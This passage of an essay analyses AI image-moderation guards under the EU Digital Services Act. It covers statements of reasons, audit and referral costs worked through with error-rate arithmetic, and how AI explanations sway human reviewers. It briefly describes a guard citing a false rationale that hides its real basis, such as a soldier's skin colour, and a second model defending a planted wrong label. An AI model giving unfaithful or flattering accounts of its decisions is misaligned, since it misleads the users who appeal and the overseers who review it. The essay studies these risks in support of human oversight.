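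The table lists the required contents. The last two columns are an interpretation of how a critic's output would fit them.

| The statement must give | Possible source | What a rationale would have to be |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The restriction, and where relevant its duration and territory | Platform's records | Not needed |
| The facts and circumstances behind the decision | Rationale | Grounded and faithful |
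| Any use of automated means | Platform's records | Not needed |
| The law or term, and why the content breaks it | Category and rationale | Policy-correct |
| How to challenge the decision | Standard text | Not needed |

The second row is the hardest to satisfy. The Act refers to "the facts and circumstances relied on in taking the decision", which excludes a true fact that played no part in the decision. Suppose a platform removes the photograph of the soldier and tells the user that the rifle is aimed at a bystander. The user appeals, shows that the rifle points at the ground, and gets the picture back. If the critic actually reacted to the soldier's skin colour, the platform has restored one picture but will keep removing others like it.

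Plausibility is the only one of the four properties that the Act doesn't require. Article 17 requires a statement to be clear, easy to understand, and as specific as reasonably possible, so that the user can appeal effectively. A clear but unconvincing reason may lead the user to make a justified appeal, which a convincing but false reason might have discouraged.

No critic described so far comes with evidence that its rationales are faithful enough for a fully automated statement. A person can avoid this problem by making the decision themselves. If a moderator looks at the photograph, reads the rule and removes the picture because it shows a gun on a children's site, the decision relied on that fact, however the critic reached its judgement. The critic's rationale becomes a draft that the moderator corrects. This works only if the moderator makes the decision rather than approving the draft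 unread.

Under Article 20 of the Act, online platforms, except most small ones, must give users at least six months to complain free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the decision on the complaint, and the platform can't leave it to automated means alone. Those staff would do better to judge the picture against the policy from scratch than to ask whether the original rationale sounds right.

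### Three ways to organise the work

A platform can have a critic write a rationale for every item, or it can run a guard that outputs only a label and generate explanations just for the cases it audits. It can also use the guard's confidence to send doubtful cases to a stronger model or a person. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* recommends combining the last two, with the fast guard ResponseGuard checking every item.

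Writing every rationale in advance produces a lot of text that nobody reads. A critic that gives its verdict first, like LlavaGuard, can write its rationale later if the platform stores the picture, the policy and the verdict. If a critic reasons before giving its verdict, the platform has to save the original reasoning, because a second run may not reproduce it.

Generating explanations only for audits takes little compute, but ResponseGuard can't write them, so a second model has to. That model can only suggest why the picture might deserve its label. If it sees the label first, it may well defend a wrong one, as models did when researchers planted wrong answers in their prompts. It is safer to have the second model judge the picture without seeing the label, and have a person review any disagreement. Neither method meets the Act's requirement to state the facts relied on, so a person would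 still have to decide on any removal.

The case for referral is based on ResponseGuard's confidence scores. Its error rate is 17.2% across all cases and 5.5% on the more confident half, so the rate on the less confident half must be 2 × 17.2 − 5.5 = 28.9%.

Suppose a platform checks 10,000 items a day, with the same error rates as in ResponseGuard's tests. Suppose also that guards make as many mistakes when they write rationales as when they don't, and that auditors correct every mistake they see.

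| Arrangement | Rationales written | Items people review | Wrong verdicts left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A rationale for every item | 10,000 | 0 | 1,720 |
| Labels only, 200 doubtful items audited | 200 | 200 | about 1,660 |
| Least confident half referred to people | Up to 5,000 | 5,000 | 275, plus the reviewers' own mistakes |

The audit corrects few verdicts, but it is an efficient way to find out what the guard gets wrong. A random sample of 200 items from the doubtful half would include about 58 wrong verdicts, compared with about 34 in a random sample of 200 from the whole day.

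Referral removes far more errors but takes far more work. In Calabrese and colleagues' study, moderators spent an average of 18.14 seconds on each post. At that rate, 5,000 items would take about 25 hours, or three to four people reviewing for seven hours each. The structured explanations saved 1.34 seconds a post, or just under two hours a day. For a platform with a million items a day, the same calculation gives about 360 reviewers. Fewer real uploads may be doubtful, since most are harmless, but a large platform would probably still want a stronger model to take most of the referred cases first.

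Handing those cases to a person or another model reduces errors only if the new reviewer is wrong on fewer than 28.9% of them. If reviewers erred on 10%, they would make 500 mistakes, and the day's total would fall from 1,720 to 775. But people also disagree about hard cases like these, and a stronger model may misjudge the same pictures as the guard. The ResponseGuard paper counts only the errors on the cases the guard keeps, so it doesn't show how well a second judge would do on the rest.

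### What to put in front of the reviewer

*Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey, describes a similar division of labour, in which models decide easy cases quickly and supply reasons to help human experts with hard ones. Reviewers most want explanations in the hard cases, but those are also the cases the model most often gets wrong.

The experiment by Sekwenz and colleagues gives a rough idea of what that could cost. Suppose reviewers of the 5,000 referred items respond to AI help as its participants did. The guard is right on 71.1% of these items, so reviewers who see its verdict with a reason would be right on

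0.711 × 86.7% + 0.289 × 46.0% = 74.9%.

That is hardly better than the guard alone. Reviewers who see arguments for both verdicts would be right on

0.711 × 82.0% + 0.289 × 74.0% = 79.7%.

The 275 errors among the items the guard keeps would bring the platform's total for the day to about 1,530 wrong verdicts in the first case and 1,290 in the second. The participants were members of the public choosing between laws, so trained moderators should do better with either format, and the direction of the result matters more than its size. By the same arithmetic, the single suggestion gives better results only if the AI is right more than about 86% of the time, and it will seldom be that accurate on a queue of doubtful cases.

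ARBITER, the text guard that writes the best case for each verdict before it decides, already produces roughly the material such a reviewer would need. For the soldier, the case for "unsafe" might rest on the rifle and the bystanders, and the case for "safe" on the checkpoint and the lowered barrel. The reviewer can check all four details in the photograph. Seeing arguments on both sides doesn't make people cautious in every respect, though. In Sekwenz and colleagues' study, when the AI suggested too broad a law, 91.7% of participants who saw both sides chose a severe measure such as removal, compared with 81.5% of those who saw one suggestion. This difference could be due to chance.

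A platform could also withhold the explanation until the reviewer has recorded a first verdict. None of the three experiments tested this. It would use up some of the time that explanations are supposed to save, but the platform could then count how often the explanation changed a reviewer's verdict, and how often the change was for the better.
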